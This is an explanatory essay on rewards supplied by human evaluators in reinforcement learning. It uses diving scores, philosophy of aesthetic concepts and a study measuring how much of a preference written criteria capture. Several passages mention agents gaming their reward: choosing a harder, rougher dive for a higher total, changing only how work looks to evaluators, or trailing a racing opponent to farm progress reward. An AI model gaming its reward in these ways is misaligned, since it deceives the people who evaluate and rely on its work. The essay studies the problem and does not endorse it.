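# Rewards from human evaluators: specifying judgements of style and quality for trained agents

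## Two sources of reward: the task and the evaluator

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring a high numerical reward. Much of the early research used games and other tasks that come with a score. But people also want trained systems to have qualities that no score measures, such as moving gracefully or writing stories that readers enjoy. The reward for these qualities usually has to come from a person who observes and judges the behaviour.

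The system that chooses the actions is the agent, and whatever it acts upon is its environment. At each time step t the environment is in some state sₜ, the agent takes an action aₜ, and the agent receives a number rₜ, the reward. For a chess program the state is the position on the board; for a walking robot it includes the angles and speeds of the joints. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. In large problems the policy is usually a neural network, which gives a probability for each possible action. A full run of states and actions from start to finish is a trajectory. Training changes the policy so as to raise the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards along a trajectory:

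G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 to the return. An agent can therefore increase its return by accepting a small loss now for a larger gain later. One policy is better than another if its return is higher on average.

The formula does not specify where the rewards come from. In the textbook case, the environment supplies a task reward, which is a function R(s, a) of the state and the action. For example, an agent playing the video game Breakout gets points for breaking bricks, and anyone with the rules and a record of the game can work out what reward it should have received.

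An evaluator reward has a different form, J(o(τ), h), where τ is the trajectory, o(τ) is what a particular person observed of it, and h is that person in their frame of mind that day. If a robot does two somersaults that differ only on the side facing away from the viewer, both get the same reward because o(τ) is the same. Two people who watch the same film of one somersault may still give different rewards, because h differs.

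The same activity can have either kind of reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games without showing them the score, relying instead on people who said which of two short clips they preferred. The kind of reward therefore depends on the training set-up rather than the game.

### How a panel scores a dive

Competitive diving mixes the two sources in a single number. Take the dive with the code 407C, an inward dive with three and a half somersaults in the tuck position, from the 10-metre platform. Suppose that seven judges give it 7.5, 7.5, 8.0, 8.0, 8.5, 8.5 and 9.0. The secretaries of the competition cancel the two highest marks and the two lowest, add the three that remain, and multiply by the dive's degree of difficulty:

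(8.0 + 8.0 + 8.5) × 3.2 = 78.4

The procedure comes from the *Diving Competition Regulations* (2024) of World Aquatics, the sport's international federation. It appears to be unchanged. The federation's *New Competition Regulations* (2026), a summary of the February 2026 amendments, lists no change to the cancelling of marks or to the multiplication, and the federation's *Diving World Cup Additional Rules and Regulations 2026* (2026) keep the panel of seven for individual events.

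The 3.2 is listed in a table. World Aquatics' *Competition Regulations* (2026) define the degree of difficulty as a number that depends on a dive's complexity and the elements it contains. The formula in World Aquatics' *Degree of difficulty* (2024) adds up components for the somersaults, the position in flight, the twists, the approach and the entry. For 407C from 10 metres, these are 2.7 for three and a half somersaults, 0.3 for an inward tuck with that much rotation, and 0.2 for the inward approach. The dive has no twists, and the entry adds nothing because the diver sees the water beforehand. Nobody has to watch the dive to calculate its difficulty. The formula also covers dives that are missing from the published tables, so a new dive gets its difficulty from the same components.

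The other factor, 24.5, comes from the judges. They mark from 0 to 10 in half points, where 7.0 to 8.0 means good and 8.5 to 9.5 very good, according to their overall impression of the "technique and grace" of the start and approach, the take-off, the flight and the entry. World Aquatics gives them a lot of guidance, some of it quite exact. For example, the body should enter the water vertically, with the feet together and the toes pointed. Some outcomes hardly involve taste, since the referee fails a dive if the twist is off by 90 degrees or more. But a run-up has to be "smooth, aesthetically pleasing", and when it is not, each judge deducts between half a point and two points "according to their opinion", without a table to set the amount.

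A higher difficulty can make up for lower marks. In the pike position, with the legs straight and the body bent at the hips, the same dive has a difficulty of 3.5. Three remaining marks of 7.5 would then give 22.5 × 3.5 = 78.75, slightly more than the tuck dive earned with marks of 8.0, 8.0 and 8.5. A diver who cared only about the total would choose the pike position and accept a less graceful dive, and so would an agent trained on the total. The judges cannot correct for this within the rules, which require them to disregard difficulty.

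### What changes for training

Judges mark a dive as it looks from where they sit, and their views differ because four of the seven normally sit on the side of the pool nearer to the board or platform and three on the far side. World Aquatics also instructs them to ignore any movement beneath the surface. Anything they cannot see, such as the strain on the diver's back, cannot affect the mark, even if it matters a great deal. Similarly, an agent trained on an evaluator's judgements can raise its reward by changing only how its work looks. A task reward can also leave out things that matter, but anyone can find the omission by reading the function. To find what an evaluator reward leaves out, one would have to know what the person could see and what they noticed.

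The marks also vary between judges and between occasions. Cancelling the extreme marks limits how much a single judge can change the score, but it does not remove the variation. If the judge who gave 9.0 had given 10, the score would still have been 78.4. But if one of the judges who gave 7.5 had given 9.0, the three remaining marks would have been 8.0, 8.5 and 8.5, and the score 80.0.

*Judging the Judges* (2018), a statistical analysis of marks in eight sports including diving, gymnastics and figure skating, found that the spread of judges' errors changes with the level of the performance. In seven of the sports, the spread follows a concave curve, and judges agree more closely about the best athletes. If the same holds for people who judge trained agents, the reward would be noisier while the agent is middling than when it is excellent. That would complicate training, because the agent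 has to pass through the middling stage first.

Dressage was the exception, and the more troubling case. The analysis found that dressage judges disagree about what a good performance is. Averaging the scores of more judges reduces random error, but if the judges hold different standards, the more precise average may reflect a standard that none of them holds. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) notes that people sometimes disagree with themselves from one day to the next, so even a single judge may not apply a consistent standard.

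Another difficulty is that an evaluator reward has no definition apart from the judging. If a program credits an agent with 10 points for a brick worth 7, the error can be found by checking the rules of the game. But nothing outside the practice of judging settles whether a dive deserved the 8.0 a judge gave it. Officials can compare the judge with the rest of the panel, and the referee may remove a judge whose judgement seems unsatisfactory, but these checks are themselves judgements.

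Christiano and colleagues faced the same limit when they evaluated how well their agents had learned. If a task had a known reward function, they measured the reward the agent earned under it. If it had none, as with the backflips they taught a simulated robot, they stated the goal in ordinary language, asked a person how well the behaviour met it, and presented videos.

Judges can still be wrong. A judge who looks away as a diver enters the water, or who confuses two divers, has made a mistake by their own standard and would presumably revise the mark after a proper look. But checking a mark against that standard requires a person to look again, which is too slow to do for every reward in a training run that needs millions.

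### Two objections

The distinction may not matter to reinforcement learning, because the mathematics is the same wherever the reward comes from. J can easily be turned into a reward of the usual kind. The agent receives zero at every step except the last, when it receives the judge's mark. The state includes the history of the trajectory, so that the reward can depend on all of it, and the environment includes the judge. The return is then well defined, and in principle any standard algorithm can be used to increase it. Christiano and colleagues say of their own method that, once a learned function supplies the rewards, what remains is "a traditional reinforcement learning problem".

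This is correct as a claim about optimisation, but it makes a person part of the environment, and a person can't be sped up. An agent can play Atari games for thousands of hours in simulation. Christiano and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to have a human supply the reward directly over that much experience, so they trained a model to predict the human's preferences and used its predictions as the reward. Any mathematical guarantees about the policy are then relative to those predictions. The model also changed during training as new judgements came in, so they chose algorithms that cope with a changing reward.

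Mathewson separates the problem of optimising a reward efficiently from the problem of obtaining a reward worth optimising. The mathematics is the same whether the reward comes from the task or from an evaluator, but that applies only to the first problem.

The other objection is that every task reward is somebody's judgement too. Mathewson argues this at length, with good examples, and says that reward comes from humans. Even the reward for the program that mastered the board game Go, which was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step, depended on a choice of rules. Rule sets for Go differ in rare cases about the final score, and the designers had to adopt one that gives a computable result for every game. For the video game Dota, OpenAI's researchers combined many signals from the game, weighting them by their own opinion of what was important as well as by experimental results.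 Training was about ten times slower when they rewarded only wins and losses. In Cart Pole, a simple exercise in which the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, a person decided that keeping it upright for longer was better.

This seems right, and it rules out any version of the distinction that sets human rewards against natural ones. The remaining difference is when the judgement happens. The designer of a task reward finishes judging before the behaviour takes place, and from then on the function returns the same number for the same state and action, however often the agent queries it and whoever is watching. An evaluator can begin only once there is some behaviour to judge. In diving, people produced the difficulty table, which a technical committee established and the federation's governing bureau approved, but no one's opinion on the day of the competition can change the 3.2.

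The two sources also differ in authority. The rules of Go define what counts as a win, so it would be odd to say that they are wrong about what winning is. A formula for gracefulness can be wrong, because people had views about which movements are graceful before anyone wrote it, and they can look at what an agent does with the formula and reject the result.

Some cases fall between task rewards and evaluator rewards. When Sony AI trained an agent for the racing game Gran Turismo, its researchers rewarded progress around the track and penalised leaving the course or hitting a wall. They then saw that an agent behind a fast opponent would learn to follow it, which earned plenty of progress reward without the risk of a collision, so they added a reward for passing. In any one training run, the reward was a function of the state of the game. Over the whole project, though, the researchers acted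 as evaluators, because they watched the agent and rewrote the function when they disliked what they saw.

### From what is valued to what is optimised

When reward comes from a person's judgement, that judgement reaches the agent through four stages: what the person values, what the person judges on a given occasion, what somebody records, and what training optimises. The specification is whatever stands in for the evaluator during training, which may be a formula, a set of labels, a learned model or a list of written criteria. A specification error is a difference between what the specification rewards and what the evaluator values. The proxy reward is the number that training actually raises.

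Something can be lost at each link, as the dive shows. A judge may value a clean entry but have a poor view of it. A judge who places the dive between 8.0 and 8.5 has to record one or the other, and the mark doesn't show whether the fault was in the take-off or the flight. There can even be a record without a judgement. If a judge falls ill and gives no mark, World Aquatics has the secretaries enter the average of the other judges' marks, to the nearest half point. Multiplying by difficulty can then put a rougher pike dive ahead of a finer tuck. An agent that trains on the total receives only the 78.4, and under enough optimisation that number can keep rising while the quality the judges were meant to reward declines.

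## Why no list of features settles whether something is graceful

Defining the quality itself would avoid these losses. If "graceful" simply meant having certain joint angles, speeds and curves, a program could score a dive for grace from film as reliably as the table gives its difficulty. The philosopher Frank Sibley (1959) argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* that no definition of this kind is possible. He was writing about art criticism and everyday talk, but his argument, if it works, applies to anyone who wants to write a formula for grace.

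Sibley distinguishes two sorts of remark. Anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can confirm that a painting uses pale colours or that a novel has a great number of characters. Seeing that the painting lacks balance or that the characters never come to life takes a further ability, which Sibley calls taste. He calls the words that require it aesthetic terms, and they include "graceful", "delicate", "elegant", "balanced" and "garish". Taste in this sense is an ability to notice things, not a liking for them, and a person with excellent eyesight may lack it.

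In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whatever is graceful is graceful because of ordinary features, such as the curve of a line or the speed of a movement.
2. A set of ordinary features could settle whether something is graceful only if conditions governed the word, either strictly, as they govern "square", or loosely, as they govern "intelligent" and "contract".
3. Conditions do not govern "graceful" in any of these ways.
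4. So no set of ordinary features settles whether something is graceful.

The opening premise is that grace depends on features such as lines and speeds. When a critic calls a vase delicate, it is fair to ask what makes it so, and a good answer might mention its pastel shades and curving lines. Sibley thinks this question is nearly always in order, though the answer may be hard to find. The claim that such features don't settle whether something is graceful is surprising only because grace depends on them.

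### Squares, intelligence and contracts

Every square is square because it has four equal sides and four right angles. Each condition is necessary, and together they are sufficient. Graceful things share no such set of conditions. A feature that makes one thing graceful may be missing from another, and Sibley thinks the variety of such features is almost endless.

The conditions for "intelligent" are looser, and the list of relevant features is open-ended. It might include following instructions, mastering facts and solving chess problems. Each feature can only count towards calling someone intelligent, so nobody can sensibly call a woman unintelligent because she is good at chess. No rule fixes in advance how many features are enough, but once she has enough of them, nobody can deny that she is intelligent.

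The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the concept of a valid contract defeasible. Offer and acceptance count towards a contract, but they are not sufficient, because fraud, duress or lunacy can void it. No list of the things that might void a contract is ever complete. Still, someone who knows that there was an offer and an acceptance, and that nothing voids the contract, knows that the contract is valid.

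Sibley claims that no list of features is enough to establish that something is "graceful" or "delicate", even if the list also rules out features that would count against it. Suppose somebody describes a vase over the telephone as slim, light, pale and gently curved, with nothing angular, heavy or bright about it. A report of this kind could establish that a contract exists, but it can't establish that the vase is delicate. The vase may turn out to be insipid when seen, because insipid and anaemic things have virtually the same typical features as delicate ones. Similarly, a painting may have all the bright colours that people associate with vigour and be neither vigorous nor garish, but simply lack character.

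Other features can count towards an aesthetic quality in one work and against it in another. Regular metre and rhyme give one poem its strength and make another monotonous. A pale colour that makes one picture delicate may spoil the delicacy of another. Sibley denies that a richer vocabulary would help, because even if we had a name or a sample for every shade and curve, the same shade would still help one work and harm another.

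The weak point is the second premise, since conditions may govern a word in other ways, and Sibley considers the most likely one. People learn to use "intelligent" largely from examples and judge new cases by precedent, as a court does. Perhaps they do the same with "graceful". Sibley replies that precedents guide us because they contain reasons that also apply to later cases. Once people have decided a clear case of intelligence, they can say which features settled it, and must then argue consistently in later cases. But someone who hasn't seen a statue can be told which features make it graceful and still wonder whether it is. This reply appeals to how people use the words and isn't a proof, though it does seem to describe their use correctly.

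### What features can still do

Sibley makes two concessions that are useful to anyone writing a reward. One is that ordinary features can rule out an aesthetic term. We can know without seeing it that a painting of one or two bars of very pale blue and grey on a pale fawn ground cannot be garish or flamboyant. Simpson (1975), in *Aesthetic Appraisal*, prefers to put this positively and say that being bright or vivid is a necessary condition of being garish. Simpson considers such conditions entirely compatible with Sibley's theory, because a necessary condition need not be sufficient.

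Someone training a simulated robot to somersault could penalise landing on its back and be fairly confident that no graceful somersault would lose reward. But the wording of such a rule matters. A painting cannot be garish if all its colours are pale, but it can be if only most of them are. Similarly, a penalty for any abrupt movement might punish a somersault whose one abrupt movement is what makes it work. A movement that breaks none of the rules may also still not be graceful.

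Sibley also concedes that some features characteristically count towards an aesthetic term. We might naturally say that a dancer is graceful because she is so light, but it would be odd to say that she is graceful because she is so heavy. Lightness is therefore reasonable to look for, but no number of such features is enough to establish that something is graceful, whereas enough abilities like skill at chess can establish that someone is intelligent. A reward for light, smooth, gently curving motion might produce graceful movement, or it might produce limp movement, since "flaccid" is one of the words Sibley lists as close neighbours of "graceful".

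### Terms that do seem to follow rules

Sibley stated the thesis too broadly, for aesthetic terms in general. Kulka gives several counterexamples in *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified*. Someone who has never seen Notre-Dame can conclude that it is Gothic from hearing that it has pointed arches, ribbed vaults and flying buttresses. An accurate account of the plot of *Anna Karenina* is enough to show that a film of it is tragic. These are descriptive terms, which classify a work without praising it.

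Many terms of disapproval also seem to follow rules. If a play repeats its first three minutes unchanged for two hours, we can safely call it boring. Sibley had already admitted in a footnote that a missing eye and a wart-covered nose may justify calling a face "ugly", but he dismissed such cases as marginal. Kulka thinks they are not, and offers three conditions for kitsch: it depicts themes highly charged with stock emotions, the viewer identifies them instantly, and the work does not substantially enrich the viewer's associations with them. The last condition weakens the example, because somebody still has to judge whether a work has enriched those associations.

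Kulka argues that if there were conditions for applying terms of praise such as "exquisitely balanced", people could follow them like a recipe, and manuals for producing masterpieces would be bestsellers. But the absence of such manuals shows only that nobody has found a recipe, which we would also expect if recipes existed and were very long. Kulka's better argument is that a partial description picks out something like a style, and any style can contain bad works as well as good ones.

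If this is right, faults are easier to specify than merits, which is inconvenient for designing rewards. Anyone can list many of the things that make a somersault clumsy, but we ask evaluators for their judgements so that the agent learns to do a graceful one.

### Reasons without principles

However, critics do give reasons for their judgements, and it is not obvious why they would if features never settle anything. Dorsch (2013) raises this objection to Sibley in *Non-Inferentialism about Justification*. If someone doubts that a painting is gaudy, we point to its colour scheme, and a critic who could never do this would lose credibility. By contrast, nobody expects a person who calls a tomato red to mention the light that its surface reflects.

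Sibley says that critics point to features to help other people see the quality for themselves. Sibley also allows that finding the responsible features may increase a critic's confidence, enrich appreciation of the work, or satisfy curiosity about it. Dorsch finds all four explanations insufficient. Two people may argue about what makes a passage of music sombre even though neither needs help hearing that it is. Curiosity does not explain much either, because aesthetic curiosity is selective. The roughly parallel lines of a painting help explain its harmony, but viewers do not care about the exact angle between them or the molecules in the paint, although the harmony depends on these too. According to Dorsch, the features that interest us are the ones that serve as evidence.

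This is a serious objection to Sibley's view that people perceive grace rather than infer it, but it weakens the claim about lists much less. Dorsch finds Sibley's case against aesthetic principles convincing, and suggests that critics reason by something like informed guessing, where a feature can support a judgement in one case without supporting it in every other. An evaluator's reasons are therefore worth collecting when designing a reward. The statement "it was graceful because of the slow turn" is evidence about that movement, but it does not justify a general bonus for slow turns.

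### A function that exists but that nobody can state

Sibley's opening premise, that grace depends on ordinary features, favours the other side because it implies that two things that differ in grace must also differ in some ordinary feature. Nick Zangwill, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment*, calls this supervenience, and holds that it is compatible with there being no laws that predict aesthetic qualities from ordinary ones. Let x be a complete description of a thing's ordinary features. Then there is a function g with g(x) = 1 if the thing is graceful and g(x) = 0 if it is not. The function exists because two things with the same complete description cannot receive different values, but this does not show that anyone can write it down.

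The philosopher Eddy Zemach, whose criticisms Kulka discusses at length, used complete descriptions against Sibley. A painting can be encoded as a long series of number triads, two numbers for a place and one for the colour there. Since the triads fix the painting, they also fix whether it is balanced. Kulka accepts this, and concludes that Sibley was wrong to write that no description, however full, could compel us to call a thing graceful. But a complete description is not a rule. A rule has the form

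for every x, if x has A and B and C … and N, then x is graceful,

and it is useful because many different things can satisfy it. If A to N describe a single painting completely, the "rule" covers that painting and its exact copies.

A sufficient condition for a quality such as balance can exist even if no one can state it. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible pictures made of a ten-by-ten grid of black or white squares. A table that listed each one as balanced or unbalanced would be a function, and being listed as balanced would be a sufficient condition of a sort. But someone with taste would have to look at every picture to fill in the table, and it would contain their judgements but no explanation of how to make a new one.

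Zemach thought that leaving a little out of a complete description would reduce certainty only a little. Kulka's counterexample is the *Mona Lisa*. If a vandal made her cross-eyed and twisted her mouth, more than 99 per cent of the triads would stay the same, but the painting would lose the air of mystery for which people admire it. So a tiny change in the description can change g abruptly.

Can anyone learn g without being able to state it? Zemach compares a person without taste to a colour-blind physicist, who cannot see red but can identify red things by measuring the light they reflect. Kulka objects that a law connects light and colour, whereas well-balanced paintings by Bellini, Jawlensky and Braque share nothing except being well balanced. This is a good reply to the claim that a simple measurement would do, but a weaker one to the claim that someone could learn g from thousands of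 examples, each with a verdict from a person of taste. Sibley imagines a man without taste who works out generalisations by observation and shrewd guessing, and admits that the man "might frequently say the right things". Kulka reads Sibley as holding that ordinary features may not even make an aesthetic judgement more probable, but that is hard to reconcile with this passage or with the concession about characteristic features.

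In principle, a model can therefore learn to approximate g from many movements and people's verdicts on them, provided that new movements resemble the old ones in the respects that matter. The *Mona Lisa* example shows that the share of a picture left unchanged is a poor measure of that resemblance. Sibley's man has the same difficulty, since a slight change in an object might ruin his calculations at any time. But the argument rules out treating the learned model as a definition of grace. If people of taste find a somersault clumsy and the model scored it as graceful, the model is wrong, as a formula would be, however well either fits the earlier cases.

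The description x may also have to include more than the object. James Shelley recounts an example from the philosopher Kendall Walton in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of the Aesthetic* (2009). Picasso's *Guernica* is violent and dynamic when seen as a painting. Walton imagines another kind of artwork, called "guernicas", with the same colours and shapes on surfaces that stand out from the wall like relief maps. Picasso's flat version would look cold and lifeless, or perhaps serene, if seen as a guernica. Someone who trains a model only on what a camera records leaves out whatever the evaluators knew about the kind of thing they were watching.

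Two judges may give the same dive different marks. A function of the dive alone cannot return both, so a model has to learn one judge's standard, learn an average, or take the judge as an input. Simpson holds that there is no test for qualities such as delicacy "apart from human agreement", and no clear difference between being delicate and being generally considered delicate within a group. On that view, a model should learn what the group agrees on, but where the group does not agree there may be nothing to learn.

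### Knowing more than one can tell

Evaluators can easily judge whether something is graceful, but they cannot simply report the standard they apply. The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, suggested that much knowledge is of this kind. People can ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance, and they can recognise a familiar face even though any description they gave would fit many other people. Polanyi's explanation was that people rely on many small clues while attending to the whole the clues form, and they lose sight of the whole when they turn their attention to the clues.

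A teacher can still teach by pointing to examples. The pupil has to work out what the examples have in common, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not say. Polanyi also thinks analysis helps. Critics can extract maxims from works of art, but applying a maxim takes the same unstated skill, so the maxims never amount to a full set of rules. Polanyi's claim is weaker than Sibley's in one respect, because it concerns what the person with the skill can put into words and would hold even if somebody else could later analyse the skill completely.

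Polanyi cites as evidence experiments in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock when they saw these syllables, but when questioned, they named the wrong ones. An evaluator who explains a high mark may similarly be wrong about what earned it.

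## How much of a judgement can be put into words

Sibley and Polanyi give reasons to expect that written criteria will miss part of what an evaluator values, but neither estimates how large that part is. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure it in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They compared how accurately people's preferences between texts can be predicted from written criteria and from the texts themselves. The difference in accuracy is the articulability gap, the part of a shared preference that a model can learn from examples but that written criteria fail to predict.

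Spangher and colleagues collected decisions that people had already made and turned them into 42 prediction tasks. Their data include 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from seven fields: software, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. Only about 16 million of the judgements are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes. The rest are totals of votes, likes and similar responses. In some tasks a gatekeeper accepts or rejects each text, as a patent examiner does. In others, experts pick the best from a pool, as a prize committee does. Others use the judgements of a crowd that votes on jokes or cites papers.

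### Three predictors of the same preference

For each task, the team built three predictors. One of them, V, uses only programs. For example, a program can check whether a proposed software change makes previously failing tests pass, or measure verb density over the course of a story to look for rising action.

VA adds written criteria. A language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, reads the whole story and scores it on criteria such as whether it can be read aloud without stumbling. A language model that grades in place of a person is called a judge model. Another model learns to combine the scores into a prediction. Some criteria came from a collection of 53,413 that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. Language models proposed others after seeing examples of preferred and rejected texts.

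Spangher and colleagues trained the full model, VAT, a language model, directly on the texts and the preferences, and also gave it the criterion scores. It can therefore learn whatever distinguishes the preferred texts, even if no one has a name for it.

V is the closest of the three to the lists that Sibley had in mind, because a program checks ordinary features. VA also allows criteria that use aesthetic words. Telling whether the rhythm of a sentence holds, for example, takes taste in Sibley's sense, and the judge model has to supply it. So the articulability gap is what remains even when the criteria can use such words.

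The team measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other text, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a Reddit forum where people write stories in reply to a prompt and readers vote on them, VA reached 0.665 and VAT 0.792. Subtracting the 0.5 that guessing would earn gives the articulated share:

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%

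The written criteria thus recovered a little over half of what the full model learned about these readers' preferences. That share is measured against what one model learned, not everything that influenced people's votes. An AUC of 0.792 is well short of 1, and the gap may reflect noise, personal taste, or something neither predictor picked up.

### Which preferences fit into criteria

Written criteria did best in software, mathematics, journalism and law, where Spangher and colleagues estimated that the criteria captured at least 85 per cent of the shared preference. The criteria missed more on some individual tasks, up to 26 per cent in mathematics and 28 per cent in software. The gaps were largest in fiction and academic peer review, at 34 to 39 per cent.

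Programs alone captured between 13 and 80 per cent, depending on the task. Even in mathematics, correctness checks barely predicted which answers people accepted on a question-and-answer site (an AUC of 0.55 at best). Written criteria, such as a brief and clear argument, predicted this better, with an AUC of about 0.65.

Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, are more hopeful about formulas. They propose that good writing has a high value of

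I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is how unpredictable a writer's choice is in general, and H(X|Y) is how unpredictable it remains once one knows the characters, the plot and the other constraints on it. A good choice is then one that few readers would have expected but that fits everything around it. In a test on 20 pairs of passages, the good passage scored higher than a deliberately degraded version every time. That is a much easier test than predicting which of two competent stories readers will prefer.

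Spangher and colleagues had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to articulate, and programs did do badly at it. But written criteria captured about 85 per cent of what the full model learned about votes on Reddit jokes. One of the two strongest criteria was misdirection followed by a reveal, which a comedian might well have suggested. The other was "virality/shareability", which comes close to asking the judge model whether people will like the joke. A person might find that criterion useless, but a language model has been trained on enough text to predict, to some extent, what spreads. Spangher and colleagues accept that how much can be articulated depends on the judge.

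Expert selections were easier to put into words than crowd votes. The differences were small in peer review, where the criteria captured 64 per cent of the predictable preference for prizes, 61 per cent for acceptance and 58 per cent for citations. The difference was much larger in fiction, where the criteria missed none of the predictable preference for experts' best-of lists but 43 per cent of it for crowd-rated stories. Experts' selections are often harder to predict, which might have made the share missed look small. However, across tasks this share was almost unrelated to how predictable the preference was (a correlation of 0.09).

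The gap also tended to be larger where more people took part in each decision, with a correlation of 0.46 over 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues connect this with the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which a group holds in norms that change too often to write down. A simpler explanation would be that a crowd contains several factions, each with criteria it could state. The team tested this in eight tasks by fitting separate criteria to identifiable subfields, and the gap did not close. But factions may not follow subfields, and for most tasks the data do not identify individual raters, so the team could not distinguish unstated shared preferences from differences between raters.

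### Other explanations for the gap

The search may simply have missed some criteria. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many animals they have not caught, and they solve it by checking how many of the latest catch they had caught before. Spangher and colleagues adapted this method, which is known as capture-recapture. Suppose that the last round of searching raised the AUC by G, and that a share μ of the criteria proposed in that round were new. They then estimate that the undiscovered criteria are worth at most

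G × μ / (1 − μ).

The bound on gains from all future rounds is Gμ + Gμ² + Gμ³ + …, as if each round added μ times as much as the one before. For example, if G were 0.004 and μ were 0.2, future rounds would add at most 0.001. For the crowd-rated stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated ceiling is 0.668. The team also checked the method by cutting its searches short at 30 points, and the later gains stayed within the bound every time.

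The bound assumes that a search finds the more valuable criteria first, so a rare but powerful criterion could invalidate it. It also covers only the kind of criteria that the search can produce. Finding the same criteria repeatedly doesn't show how many of other kinds exist. No expert in any of the seven fields wrote a rubric for the study, and Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that such a rubric might capture what theirs did not.

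Better wording and judge models that applied the criteria better could narrow the gap of 0.127 substantially, but the projected ceiling for the criteria stayed below the full model in every case. The team estimated that, across all tasks, perfecting the wording would add at most 0.05 and an ideal judge model at most 0.031. Other ways of combining the scores, from simple regression to neural networks, made no difference.

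The full model might also have succeeded for the wrong reasons. Horror prompts, for example, might attract both more first-person stories and more votes, so a model could learn to favour the first person. To find such spurious features, the team scrambled texts to see whether the model could still predict the votes, checked which features merely accompanied others, and asked a language model whether each feature had anything to do with quality. To test this audit, they added a footnote mark to 55 per cent of the popular jokes and 15 per cent of the others, and the audit detected the mark. They then removed spurious features from the texts, compared only texts that matched on those features, or corrected the scores statistically.

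These corrections lower the full model's AUC on the crowd-rated stories from 0.79 towards 0.73 as the list of spurious features grows. If the criteria still scored 0.665, the articulated share would then be 0.165 / 0.23, or about 72 per cent, well above the 57 per cent calculated earlier. That overstates the criteria's share, because the same corrections may lower their score too, and Spangher and colleagues put the part beyond the criteria at 34 to 43 per cent for this task. The estimate also depends heavily on which features count as spurious, which is partly a matter of judgement, since some readers do prefer horror, for example.

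Two people also read texts that scored highly under the full model but not under the criteria. They most often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea, so at least some of what the criteria had missed could be put into words. But none of the team's attempts to name the missing part, including this one, closed more than 0.025 of the gap. A judge model that reads one story at a time may be unable to score novelty, for example, because novelty depends on what the forum's readers have already seen many times.

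Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown the gap to be tacit knowledge "as a person holds it". They define it by a failure of prediction, and they have ruled out several other causes, which is weaker than showing that tacit knowledge is the cause.

### Choosing by the criteria

People use a specification to choose between particular outputs, and a gap in average accuracy might not affect those choices. So Spangher and colleagues took groups of texts that answered the same question or prompt and used each predictor to pick one. In 13 of 16 tasks, the full model picked the text that people had chosen more often than the predictor based on the criteria did. For the crowd-rated stories, its advantage was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 to 11. When the two picked different stories and one of them was the readers' choice, the full model was right about three times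 in five. For citations of academic papers, it was right more than four times in five in the same situation.

They also report that stressing articulated criteria loses preferences that nobody has articulated. To test this, they generated new texts for each prompt, making a pool of 18 answers from three language models given various instructions, such as to write casually or in a literary style, together with real human answers. Both predictors ranked the pool. On average, the full model's top-ranked answer was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, but the criteria's top-ranked answer was only at about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking.

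Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria gave higher scores for escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model gave higher scores for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. For a prompt that asked for a story about a necromancer, the story ranked highest by the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice. Half of it was dialogue, and it got full marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The story ranked highest by the full model was a first-person account without dialogue, which got full marks for voice and none for escalation or payoff.

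This is weaker evidence than the test on human choices. No person judged the generated texts, so both rankings could be wrong, and the team did not train an agent on either predictor. Some of the asymmetry may be built in, because the full model can use the criterion scores, while the criteria don't include whatever else the full model has learned. The 60th percentile is still above the middle of the pool, so by the full model's standard, choosing by the criteria was better than choosing at random, though it gave up much of what a better choice could have gained.

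### Asking evaluators for their reasons

Nobody in that study asked the voters or the prize committees why they chose as they did. Their answers might not have revealed the missing criteria. Polanyi held that we know more than we can tell, and Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often cannot report what influenced their judgement but give reasons anyway.

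In one experiment, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a graphic description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, with average ratings less than 0.1 apart on a seven-point scale. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. A designer who believed them would add a criterion for graphic domestic detail, and an agent trained on that criterion would learn to supply detail that did not make its writing more moving.

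People can also mistake the effect of a judgement for its cause. In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. These students denied that disliking the man had affected their ratings of his accent, and said they disliked him partly because of it. When evaluators are asked to score several criteria separately, their overall impression can likewise influence every score.

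Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions from general beliefs about what causes what. Their evidence is that people who had not met an influence predicted much the same effect as people who had met it wrongly reported. For example, students whose extract lacked the description of the crib guessed that it would have made the extract more moving. If they are right, a designer may be able to guess most of an evaluator's reasons without showing the evaluator anything.

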